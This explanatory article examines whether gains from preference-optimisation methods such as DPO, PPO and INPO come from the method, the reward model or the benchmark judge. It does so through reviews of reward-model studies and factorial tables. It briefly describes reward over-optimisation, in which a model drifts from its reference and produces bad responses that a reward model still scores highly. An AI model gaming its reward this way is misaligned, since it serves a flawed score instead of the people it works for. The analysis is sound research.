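# Testing whether preference-optimisation gains come from the training method, the reward model or the judge

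## The training method, the reward model and the judge

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that steers the model towards responses that people prefer, or that another model standing in for people ranks higher. Developers usually train a model to predict text from a large corpus, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then train it on comparisons between answers to the same question. ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Claude all went through preference optimisation, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024).

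Researchers have proposed many preference-optimisation methods, and a paper that proposes a new one typically reports a higher benchmark score than its predecessors. The gain may come from the training method, the reward model that supplied the training signal, or the judge that scored the result.

### One prompt through the pipeline

The reference model, which is the fine-tuned model before preference optimisation, samples two or more responses to a prompt such as "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" One response might be short and correct, and another longer, with bullet points and a mistake in the middle. A human labeller can rank them, but often a reward model does, which is a neural network that scores responses. The training method then uses the ranking to change the model's parameters so that responses like the higher-ranked one become more probable. After many thousands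 of prompts, the developer picks one saved version of the model (a checkpoint) and runs it on a separate set of benchmark prompts, where a judge scores its responses.

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) built preference pairs from 120,000 prompts. They sampled several responses to each prompt from the reference model and scored them with a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM. The highest-scoring response became the winner of the pair and a random one became the loser. So the reward model's scores determined which responses entered the training data as well as which of them won.

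### Scalar reward models and pairwise preference models

A scalar reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from a language model by swapping the part that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single score. People supply comparisons, though, not scores, and the standard bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

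$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that $y_1$ wins the comparison, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the short answer about bread has a reward of 2 and the long one a reward of 1, the formula gives the short one a 73% chance of winning. Adding five to both rewards would not change this, because the formula depends only on their difference. To train the reward model, a developer collects pairs with a known winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ and minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over them, which pushes the winner's reward above the loser's.

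A reward model that gives each response one number always produces a single ranking. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the rewards differ by one at each step, so A must beat C 88% of the time. But people's preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the field, point out that this can happen when a different quality decides each comparison.

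A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and two responses together and predicts which response is better, often with a probability. A chatbot instructed to compare two answers is already a pairwise preference model. Eight responses need only eight scores from a scalar model, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons from a pairwise one. The pairwise verdict can also depend on which response comes first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showed both answers to a model, then repeated the comparison with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. This was a hard test because the answers were close to indistinguishable, and the models are now old. A scalar model cannot have this problem, because it scores each response separately.

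Most training methods need a numerical reward for each response, so a pairwise model's comparisons must be converted into rewards. Sun and colleagues list one approach, which defines a response's reward as its average probability of beating other responses from the model being trained.

### What the methods optimise

The best-known methods share one objective. Write $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model:

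$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the model writes. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only accurate on responses somewhat like those it was trained on. A model that moves far enough from the reference will produce bad responses that score well, a failure known as reward over-optimisation.

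Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that optimises this objective directly. At each training step the model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the parameters to make responses that scored above expectation more likely. PPO trains an extra network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does not use a value model. According to Sun and colleagues, it samples several responses to each prompt and compares the reward of each with the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares responses within a group instead of using a value model, and it rescales the rewards by their spread. All three methods need the reward model at every step to score responses that did not exist when it was trained.

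Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same objective by another route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the model that maximises the objective has an exact form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model. The reward of a response equals $\beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

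$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss is the loss for training a reward model, with the language model's log-ratio in place of the reward. It raises the probability of winners relative to losers, and pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little influence. The equivalence with the shared objective holds at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi stress that nothing in the loss enforces the KL constraint during training, and they say this is why DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

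Ordinary DPO works offline. It trains on response pairs that were ranked once, before training starts, so it cannot learn from a good response that is missing from the data. Iterative DPO works in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a preference model ranks them, and DPO trains on the ranked responses, often with the latest model as the new reference. Online DPO shortens each round to a single training step, so it uses the reward model much as PPO does.

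Offline DPO has a reward model whenever a model produced the preference labels. Replacing that model changes the training signal, just as replacing the scorer in PPO does, even if the paper lists the labelling model under "data".

### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence on preference optimisation comes from three benchmarks, dating from 2023 and 2024, in which a language model scores answers to open-ended questions. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench. AlpacaEval 2 is the second version of a Stanford leaderboard, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scoring rule that most papers now use for it. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard.

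| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Original judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | None | GPT-4 | Average grade out of 10 over 160 turns |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Average probability that the judge prefers the system's response, as a percentage |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate from five-point verdicts, with each pair in both orders |

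MT-Bench covers eight categories, from writing to maths, with ten hand-written questions in each. The judge grades one answer at a time, so a system's score doesn't depend on other systems' answers. Zheng and colleagues chose this format because it is cheap and simple. They warned that it may miss subtle differences, and that absolute grades are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if someone changes the judge.

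AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate, where 50% means that the judge finds the system as good as GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate favours longer responses. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against the same model without that instruction rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. They correct for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the system, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two responses. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate if the responses were equally long. After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 51.6% with the instruction to be detailed and 41.9% with the instruction to be concise. The raw and corrected scores can differ by several points, so a result quoted only as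 "AlpacaEval 2" is ambiguous.

For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues started from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate the prompts on qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, then sampled two from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The resulting 500 prompts lean towards technical problems. The judge writes its own answer before comparing the two responses, and it rates its preference on a five-point scale so that a large loss counts more than a narrow one. It judges each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts. A Bradley-Terry model turns these into a win rate, using a strength for each system instead of a reward for each response. Li and colleagues also offer a version that corrects for length and formatting.

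These settings can change. Users can choose the judge in AlpacaEval, though Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval* package recommends a GPT-4 Turbo configuration and uses it by default. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary page and not a strong source, dates the last update of the official leaderboard to December 2024. It also reports that the software gained a GPT-4.1 judge in August 2025, whose scores are not comparable with the published ones. Arena-Hard has a second version, which NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Skills sets up with 750 questions and with OpenAI's o3-mini as the opponent, so two papers that report "Arena-Hard" scores can have measured different things.

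### Two meanings of "judge"

The word "judge" has two uses in this literature, and confusing them causes problems. Zheng and colleagues use it for a model that evaluates finished chatbots. Sun and colleagues call Nemotron-4-340B-RM, the reward model that labels their training data, the "Ground-Truth Judge", and they mention an LLM "judge" as another way to label preferences. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for evaluators, also tests reward models and treats the response each one scores higher as its verdict.

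The *training reward model* labels or scores responses during training, and the *judge* scores the finished system on a benchmark. Either role can be filled by a scalar reward model or by a chatbot prompted to compare responses. Sun and colleagues deliberately used one network for both roles because they wanted to know which training method best satisfies a given set of preferences.

A preference model can enter an experiment at four points:

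- It can label the data, as in the 120,000-prompt set above.
- It can score fresh responses while training runs, as in PPO.
- It can help to choose the checkpoint and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as $\beta$ that the developer fixes by trial. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 held-out prompts for this.
- It can produce the final score.

Papers tend to describe the final judge carefully, but the choice of checkpoints is easier to overlook. A developer who keeps whichever checkpoint scores best with GPT-4 Turbo has let that judge influence the result before the official evaluation begins. Training labels can have a similar effect. One of the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues trained on is labelled with GPT-4's preferences, and their evaluation suite includes AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. When this kind of link between the judge and a model's development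 inflates the score, it is called preference leakage.

### A table with two empty cells

Laboratories commonly train a starting model with an established method and an older reward model, then train the same starting model with their new method and a new reward model. In an invented example, the first trained model wins 40% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and the second wins 48%.

| | Old reward model | New reward model |
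|---|---|---|
| **Old method** | 40% | not run |
| **New method** | not run | 48% |

Suppose the old method scores 40% with the old reward model, and the new method scores 48% with the new one. How much of the eight-point gain comes from the method depends on the two untested combinations, although the paper's title will probably credit the method with all of it. If the old method also scored 48% with the new reward model, and the new method scored 40% with the old one, the whole gain would come from the reward model. If those two results were swapped, it would all come from the method. If both combinations scored 44%, each change would be worth four points. If both scored 40%, neither change would help without the other, and the gain would come entirely from their interaction.

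Two more training runs would settle which of these is true, at least when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. But the new reward model may have learned preferences from GPT-4's labels that GPT-4 Turbo shares, and training may have passed them on. To test this, the laboratory would have to score all four models' responses again with an unrelated judge.

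## What happens when only the reward model changes

To measure the effect of the reward model directly, a laboratory can train the same starting model several times with one method, changing only the reward model, and score all the results with one judge. This takes a full training run per reward model, so most researchers use a test that needs less compute. They collect pairs of responses in which they already know the better one, and measure the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Developers often use accuracy to choose a reward model for training. Several groups ran the full experiment in 2024 and 2025, and their results show how much the choice matters and how far accuracy can guide it.

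### People vote on nine reward models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human voters as the judge. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for preference optimisation with a reward model.) They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, and had nine reward models score all 128,000 responses. For each prompt, they trained with a DPO pair in which the winner was the highest-scoring response and the loser was the response at a randomly drawn rank. The prompts, responses, random draws and training procedure were the same for all nine reward models, so the runs differed only in the scores.

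Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained models with each other and with three unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024. They cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer. The table gives the scores, with 95% intervals of about ±10 points. The last column shows how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, averaged over five tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following.

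| Reward model used for the labels | Arena score after DPO | Accuracy on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 0.69 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 0.62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 0.64 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 0.61 |
| *None (starting model)* | *1178* | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 0.56 |
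| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 0.63 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 0.61 |

The best and worst of the trained models are 44 points apart, so on the Arena's scale the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. The difference is nearly as large as the 50 points between the unmodified 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Training with the best reward model closed three quarters of that 50-point gap, and training with four of the nine closed none of it. A researcher who had tried DPO with only one of those four would have concluded that DPO does nothing for the 8-billion-parameter model.

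A reward model's size was a poor guide to its ranking. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model beat its 20-billion sibling by 31 points, and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model finished last, level with the three above it. Four of the paper's authors had also worked on the Athene models that came top. The voting was blind, so this could not sway the voters. However, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts also came from Chatbot Arena, so the test suited reward models good at predicting what Arena visitors like.

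To find a test that would have predicted these scores with little compute, Frick and colleagues scored the nine reward models on many metrics. The best predictor was accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the final scores. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a model in training can exploit any category where the reward model is unreliable. Metrics that test whether a reward model ranks whole chatbots correctly had almost no correlation with the final scores, and RewardBench, until then the standard test of reward models, had a negative correlation.

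These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With nine data points, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and this one was the best of several dozen combinations of metric and prompt category. The negative result for RewardBench is partly due to how the reward models were selected. All nine were chosen from among those that did well on RewardBench, so their scores on it can predict little about the remaining differences between them.

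### Seventeen reward models under PPO

RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four on 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores about 25%. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also tested whether a reward model's score predicts the results of training with it. They started with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Allen Institute for AI model fine-tuned on examples but not yet put through preference optimisation, and trained it using PPO with each of 17 of their own reward models. They measured the results by average score on nine tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite, where the starting model scored 54.1.

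| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the trained model, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same family, deliberately or otherwise poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different family, or trained on different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The nine matched reward models differed by up to almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the final scores after training differed by at most 1.2 points and did not follow the benchmark ranking. Training with the reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark gave a final score of 60.2, while training with the one that scored 68.7 gave 59.8.

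The five mismatched reward models did worse, although they scored highly on RewardBench 2. Three were built from Llama 8B Instruct, which is related to the Tulu model but had different post-training. The best of these on the benchmark, at 72.9, raised the trained model's score by only 0.4 points. The other two were built from the Tulu model but trained only on a preference collection with different prompts, and the models trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5. So reward models that all scored highly on the benchmark produced gains of between 0.4 and 6.6 points.

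The correlation between benchmark score and final score is +0.72 across all 17 reward models, but this depends on the three poor ones. Without them, it is −0.72. The benchmark can identify a broken reward model, but among the rest it ranked the mismatched ones highest.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of best-of-N sampling much better than those of PPO, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no training. The Llama-based reward model that scored 72.9 had the highest best-of-N average of the 17, at 56.4, but only the three poor reward models did worse than it under PPO. Choosing from a fixed set of responses is close to what the benchmark tests, whereas PPO also needs reliable scores for the new responses the model writes as it trains.

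Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own base model a little higher than other reward models do. This could partly explain the drop, but they did not test the link. The gap remained when they reran the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty. The result is limited because all 17 runs started from one model. It is also limited because they report the best checkpoint's score across several hyperparameter settings, which raises every score and may make the nine matched reward models look more alike than they are.

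### The dispute over accuracy

Three papers on similar questions reached conclusions that seem to conflict, but their experiments differ in almost every respect. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, found that better reward models produce better trained models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that moderately accurate reward models produce better trained models than the most accurate ones do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward model works for training.

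| | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Alpaca-7B | T5-small, T5-base and T5-large | Pythia-2.8B |
| Task | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Long answers to ambiguous factual questions | General instructions |
| Method | PPO | PPO | RLOO |
| Reward models | Four, of about 7 billion parameters | Versions of one small architecture, Longformer, stopped at different points in training | Five trained ones, the "true" reward, and a flattened copy of it |
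| Accuracy | 46% to 78% | 44% to 77% | 59% to 66% on the model's own responses; 100% for the last two |
| Judge | The reward model Starling-34B, GPT-4, and three human annotators | Three reward models, 70% to 78% accurate | ArmoRM, which also supplies the "true" reward |

In *Elephant in the Room*, both human annotators and GPT-4 judged that the two more accurate reward models produced better trained models than the two less accurate ones. The four reward models had accuracies of 46.3% (Beaver-7B), 70.2% (Ziya-7B), 72.0% (Pythia-6.9B) and 78.2% (Starling-7B) on a cleaned set of test pairs. The judges compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. In the same order, the trained models won 51%, 58%, 80% and 80% of comparisons according to the human annotators, and 56%, 62%, 78% and 79% according to GPT-4.

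The automatic judge and the people agree less about the top two runs. Starling-34B, the automatic judge, scored the Starling-7B run higher on the mixed test set (−7.5 against −7.7) and the Pythia run higher on the helpfulness prompts. Because Starling-34B and Starling-7B belong to the same family, a narrow lead for Starling-7B from this judge is weak evidence. The people recorded equal numbers of wins for the two runs, though the Starling run lost fewer comparisons, 2% against 8%. The experiment therefore supports the broad claim that a reward model at or below chance trains a worse model than one that is right three times in four. It provides little evidence about the difference between 72% and 78% accuracy, which is the kind of choice developers usually face.

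A second experiment in the same paper used PRO, which trains on a reward model's ranking of responses without reinforcement learning. GPT-4 favoured the run with Starling-34B over the run with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. This comparison adds little evidence because it covers only two reward models, which differ greatly in size.

Researchers cannot compare runs that use different reward models by their training reward, because each reward model has its own scale. The run with Beaver-7B reached the highest average reward during training but produced the worst model, while the run with Starling-7B had the lowest reward and produced the best.

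Chen and colleagues trained reward models to detect whether an answer was relevant, factual and complete, and saved versions of varying accuracy during training. They then used these versions to train T5 language models with PPO. For every quality and every size of T5, a moderately accurate reward model gave the best result. They suggest that very accurate reward models lead the language model to overfit.

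The most accurate training reward models reached 69% accuracy on relevance, 77% on factuality and 70% on completeness. The reward models used as judges reached 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. The judge is the weak point because, with a lead of less than one point over the reward model it is checking, it cannot reliably detect when that reward model has misdirected training.

A peak at moderate accuracy could also have a simpler explanation, which is noise between runs. If accuracy stopped mattering above some floor, as Malik and colleagues found for their nine matched reward models, the best result would fall at random among the models above it. With twenty such models, the most accurate would come first only one time in twenty, so a researcher would nearly always see the "paradox" of a less accurate model doing best. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues would need repeated runs with different random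 seeds. Their settings list one seed, and the paper presents the results as surface plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They also caution that they used one dataset, one reward-model architecture and small language models. The experiment shows that the most accurate reward model need not come first in a given set of runs, but it is weak evidence for aiming at moderate accuracy.

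**Why accuracy is not enough.** Accuracy records only which of two responses gets the higher reward, and ignores by how much. Razin and colleagues show why the size of the gap matters. In the simplest kind of model, which has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible response $y$, the slope that training follows at the start is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\big] = \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

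where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the responses that the model currently writes. If all the likely responses have rewards close to this average, every slope is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

Suppose the model answers the question about bread with the short correct answer half the time and the long flawed one the other half. One reward model scores these answers 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the pair correctly, so both are perfectly accurate here, but the slopes are 80 times steeper with the second.

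If the first reward model scored everything on a compressed scale, multiplying its rewards by 80 would fix this. Razin and colleagues rule out that explanation by putting all reward models on the same overall scale. A reward model can still spread its rewards in the wrong place, for example by separating sensible answers sharply from gibberish that the model being trained never writes, while giving all the sensible answers about the same reward.

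They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the reward over the model's current responses. They first prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance at the start of training to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher. The bound does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. For the simple kind of model above only, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost entirely inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the model being trained.

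The five trained reward models learned from different mixtures of responses, ranging from pairs generated entirely by Pythia-2.8B itself to pairs taken entirely from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. For all five, ArmoRM's scores determined which response in each pair was preferred.

| Share of training pairs written by the model itself | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |
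| Accuracy on the model's own responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on the dataset's responses | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |

In the last two rows, the scores in one rise as those in the other fall. Someone choosing by a benchmark of other models' responses would pick the reward model on the right, which is the worst of the five on the responses that training will produce. In the experiment, training with reward models of this kind gave poor results and tended to cause reward over-optimisation.

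After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations are largely due to the flattened copy of ArmoRM, which ranks every pair correctly but has a variance of only 0.111. The experimenters built it to show that accuracy alone is not enough. The correlations are also based on only seven reward signals. Accuracy probably determines whether training moves in the right direction and variance how fast, and a short training run will show both.

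A test with four public reward models supports this. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so ArmoRM's score did not rise accordingly. The best of the four reward models varied with the starting model's family (Pythia or Llama 3.2) and size. This fits what Malik and colleagues found, that a reward model can be good for one model and nearly useless for a closely related one, though they did not measure variance as the cause. ArmoRM was used in place of human preferences throughout, so the experiments are evidence about how training behaves but don't show whether people would have liked the results.

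These papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A bad reward model damages the model trained with it, and this was as clear to the human annotators in *Elephant in the Room* as it was in the benchmark results in *RewardBench 2*. Once reward models are decent, a few points of accuracy on responses the trained model didn't write predict very little about its quality.

### Beside the effect of the method

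Whether a reward-model effect is large depends on how it compares with the effects of other changes. Ivison and colleagues made the most direct comparison by varying four things separately on one model, TÜLU 2 13B. They scored every run on 11 benchmarks, most of which have right answers, and averaged the results over six categories of skill. The starting model scored 56.8.

| What they changed | What they kept fixed | Effect on the overall average |
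|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset (14 versions) | DPO | Scores from 51.5 to 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO (five datasets) | Dataset | Gains of 0.1 to 1.2, mean 0.7 |
| Reward model (four) | PPO and its prompts | Scores from 61.6 to 62.8 |
| Adding maths and coding prompts (four reward models) | PPO and the reward model | Losses of 0.3 to 0.7 |

The authors rank the four in importance as data, method, reward model and prompts. Data clearly comes first, even though part of its range comes from two sets of Chatbot Arena votes that pushed the model below its starting point. These made it much less safe: its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. (The same website's voters were the judge for Frick and colleagues, who would not have seen this as a failure unless the voters minded.)

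It is less clear whether the training method or the reward model matters more. The largest gain from switching to PPO was 1.2 points, the same as the gap between the best and worst reward models. On individual benchmarks, the reward model often made a larger difference. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ranged from 51.0% to 58.0% depending on the reward model, while PPO's reported advantage in maths was at most 2.5 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate ranged from 25.7% to 31.6%, while the average gain from PPO was 3.4 points. A range over four reward models is bound to look larger than an average over five datasets, so these results don't prove that the reward model matters more, but they do make it hard to rank the two with confidence.

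The "data" row also includes some reward-model effect, because changing the dataset changes the prompts, the responses and the preference labels together. One comparison comes close to isolating the labels. UltraFeedback has an overall grade for each response and separate grades for qualities such as helpfulness. DPO scored 60.3 with pairs chosen by the overall grade and 61.0 with pairs chosen by the average of the separate grades. This 0.7 difference is as large as the average gain from replacing DPO with PPO.

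RewardBench scores were a poor predictor of PPO results here too. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, gave the lowest overall average, 61.6, while the model with the lowest RewardBench score, 61.0, gave an average of 62.2.

Malik and colleagues' 2025 experiments, on a newer model, suggest that the training method matters even less. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a released model with the same starting point and trained on the preference data used for most of their reward models, scored 60.3. Their PPO runs with matched reward models scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Replacing a matched reward model with one from Llama 8B Instruct lowered the score by three to six points. The comparison between DPO and PPO is rough because the DPO model came from a separate project with its own tuning, but a mismatched reward model would have hidden any plausible advantage of PPO.

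These experiments all swapped reward models under one method at a time. Frick and colleagues used only DPO, so InternLM2-7B's good results might not carry over to PPO, where training can favour responses that the reward model overrates. Ivison and colleagues tested their four reward models only under PPO. With UltraFeedback, PPO led DPO by 62.2 to 61.0, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO to 62.8. They did not use the larger reward model to relabel the data for DPO. Relabelling might have added 0.6 points to DPO as well, leaving PPO's lead at 1.2, or 1.8 points, erasing the lead. A swap under one method cannot measure this interaction, meaning how much the reward model's effect depends on the method.

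## Crossing training methods with reward models

To measure the interaction, a laboratory has to train a model with each combination of training method and reward model, keeping the starting model, prompts and judge the same. This is called a factorial design, and with two methods and two reward models it takes four training runs. Three papers on new training methods, from 2024 and 2025, contain tables of this kind. None of them gives the interaction, but it can be calculated from the published scores.

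### The additive model

The standard way to read such a table is to split each score into five parts:

$$S_{ij} = \mu + M_i + R_j + I_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the benchmark score of the model trained with method $i$ and reward model $j$, and $\mu$ is the average over all cells. $M_i$ is how far method $i$'s average lies above or below $\mu$, and $R_j$ is the same quantity for reward model $j$. With only these terms, every method would gain the same number of points from a better reward model. The interaction term $I_{ij}$ is how much better or worse a particular combination does than $\mu + M_i + R_j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the noise between runs.

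With two methods and two reward models, subtraction is enough. The method effect with reward model $j$ is $S_{\text{new},j} - S_{\text{old},j}$, and the interaction is the difference between the two method effects:

$$(S_{\text{new},2} - S_{\text{old},2}) - (S_{\text{new},1} - S_{\text{old},1})$$

The interaction is the difference between the new method's lead with one reward model and its lead with the other, so it is zero when the two leads are equal. With only one run per cell, nobody can tell the interaction from noise. The interaction contains the noise from four scores, while a method effect contains the noise from two, so a table of single runs can show a lead much more easily than it can show that the lead depends on the reward model.

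### INPO with a scalar and a pairwise model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, argued that training should not assume people's preferences form a single ranking, because they do not always do so. Their method, INPO, treats training as a game that the model plays against itself. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the goal is a model that would win at least half of its comparisons against any other model. Such a model exists even when preferences are circular.

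INPO works in three rounds. In each round, the current model writes eight responses to every prompt in a new set, and a preference model picks the best and the worst. INPO then trains the model until the gap between their log-probabilities exceeds a baseline gap by a fixed margin. The baseline is one third of the gap under the reference model plus two thirds of the gap under the previous round's model. Iterative DPO, the main comparison, runs the same rounds with the DPO loss.

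The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had been fine-tuned on examples but not preference-optimised. They trained it with each method under two preference models, a scalar reward model and a pairwise preference model, and kept each benchmark's original judge.

| Benchmark | Iterative DPO, scalar | Iterative DPO, pairwise | INPO, scalar | INPO, pairwise | Method effect, scalar | Method effect, pairwise | Interaction |
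|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 42.6 | 9.3 | 14.1 | +4.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 24.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 37.8 | 10.5 | 8.2 | −2.3 |
| MT-Bench | 8.22 | 8.29 | 8.27 | 8.43 | 0.05 | 0.14 | +0.09 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the four cells average 34.25. INPO's average is 5.85 points higher than that, and the pairwise model's is 1.3 points higher. The additive part of the formula therefore predicts 41.4 for INPO with the pairwise model. The actual score is 42.6, which leaves 1.2 points for interaction and noise. The other three cells also differ from their predictions by 1.2 points, with alternating signs, and the absolute values of the four differences sum to 4.8.

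INPO leads in all six comparisons, so its lead holds with either reward model. The evidence is stronger on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where INPO with the scalar reward model, which gave it the lower scores, still beats iterative DPO with the pairwise model (37.6 against 28.5, and 34.7 against 29.6). A better reward model therefore can't explain INPO's lead on those two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, INPO loses its lead in the same comparison (8.27 against 8.29).

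The size of the lead is much less certain. With the pairwise model, it is 1.5 times as large as with the scalar model on AlpacaEval 2, but smaller on Arena-Hard. It also depends on where training starts. When Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained with preference optimisation, INPO led iterative DPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 (41.8 against 35.4) and 5.4 on Arena-Hard. The 42.6 quoted in the abstract is the highest score of the four cells.

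Zhang and colleagues note that the pairwise model generally gave better results, and they take this as support for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. The table only weakly supports that explanation. The DPO loss is built on Bradley-Terry, so if the benefit came from preferences that no single ranking can express, INPO should gain more from the pairwise model than iterative DPO does. It did on AlpacaEval 2 (5.0 points versus 0.2), but on Arena-Hard iterative DPO gained more (5.4 points versus 3.1).

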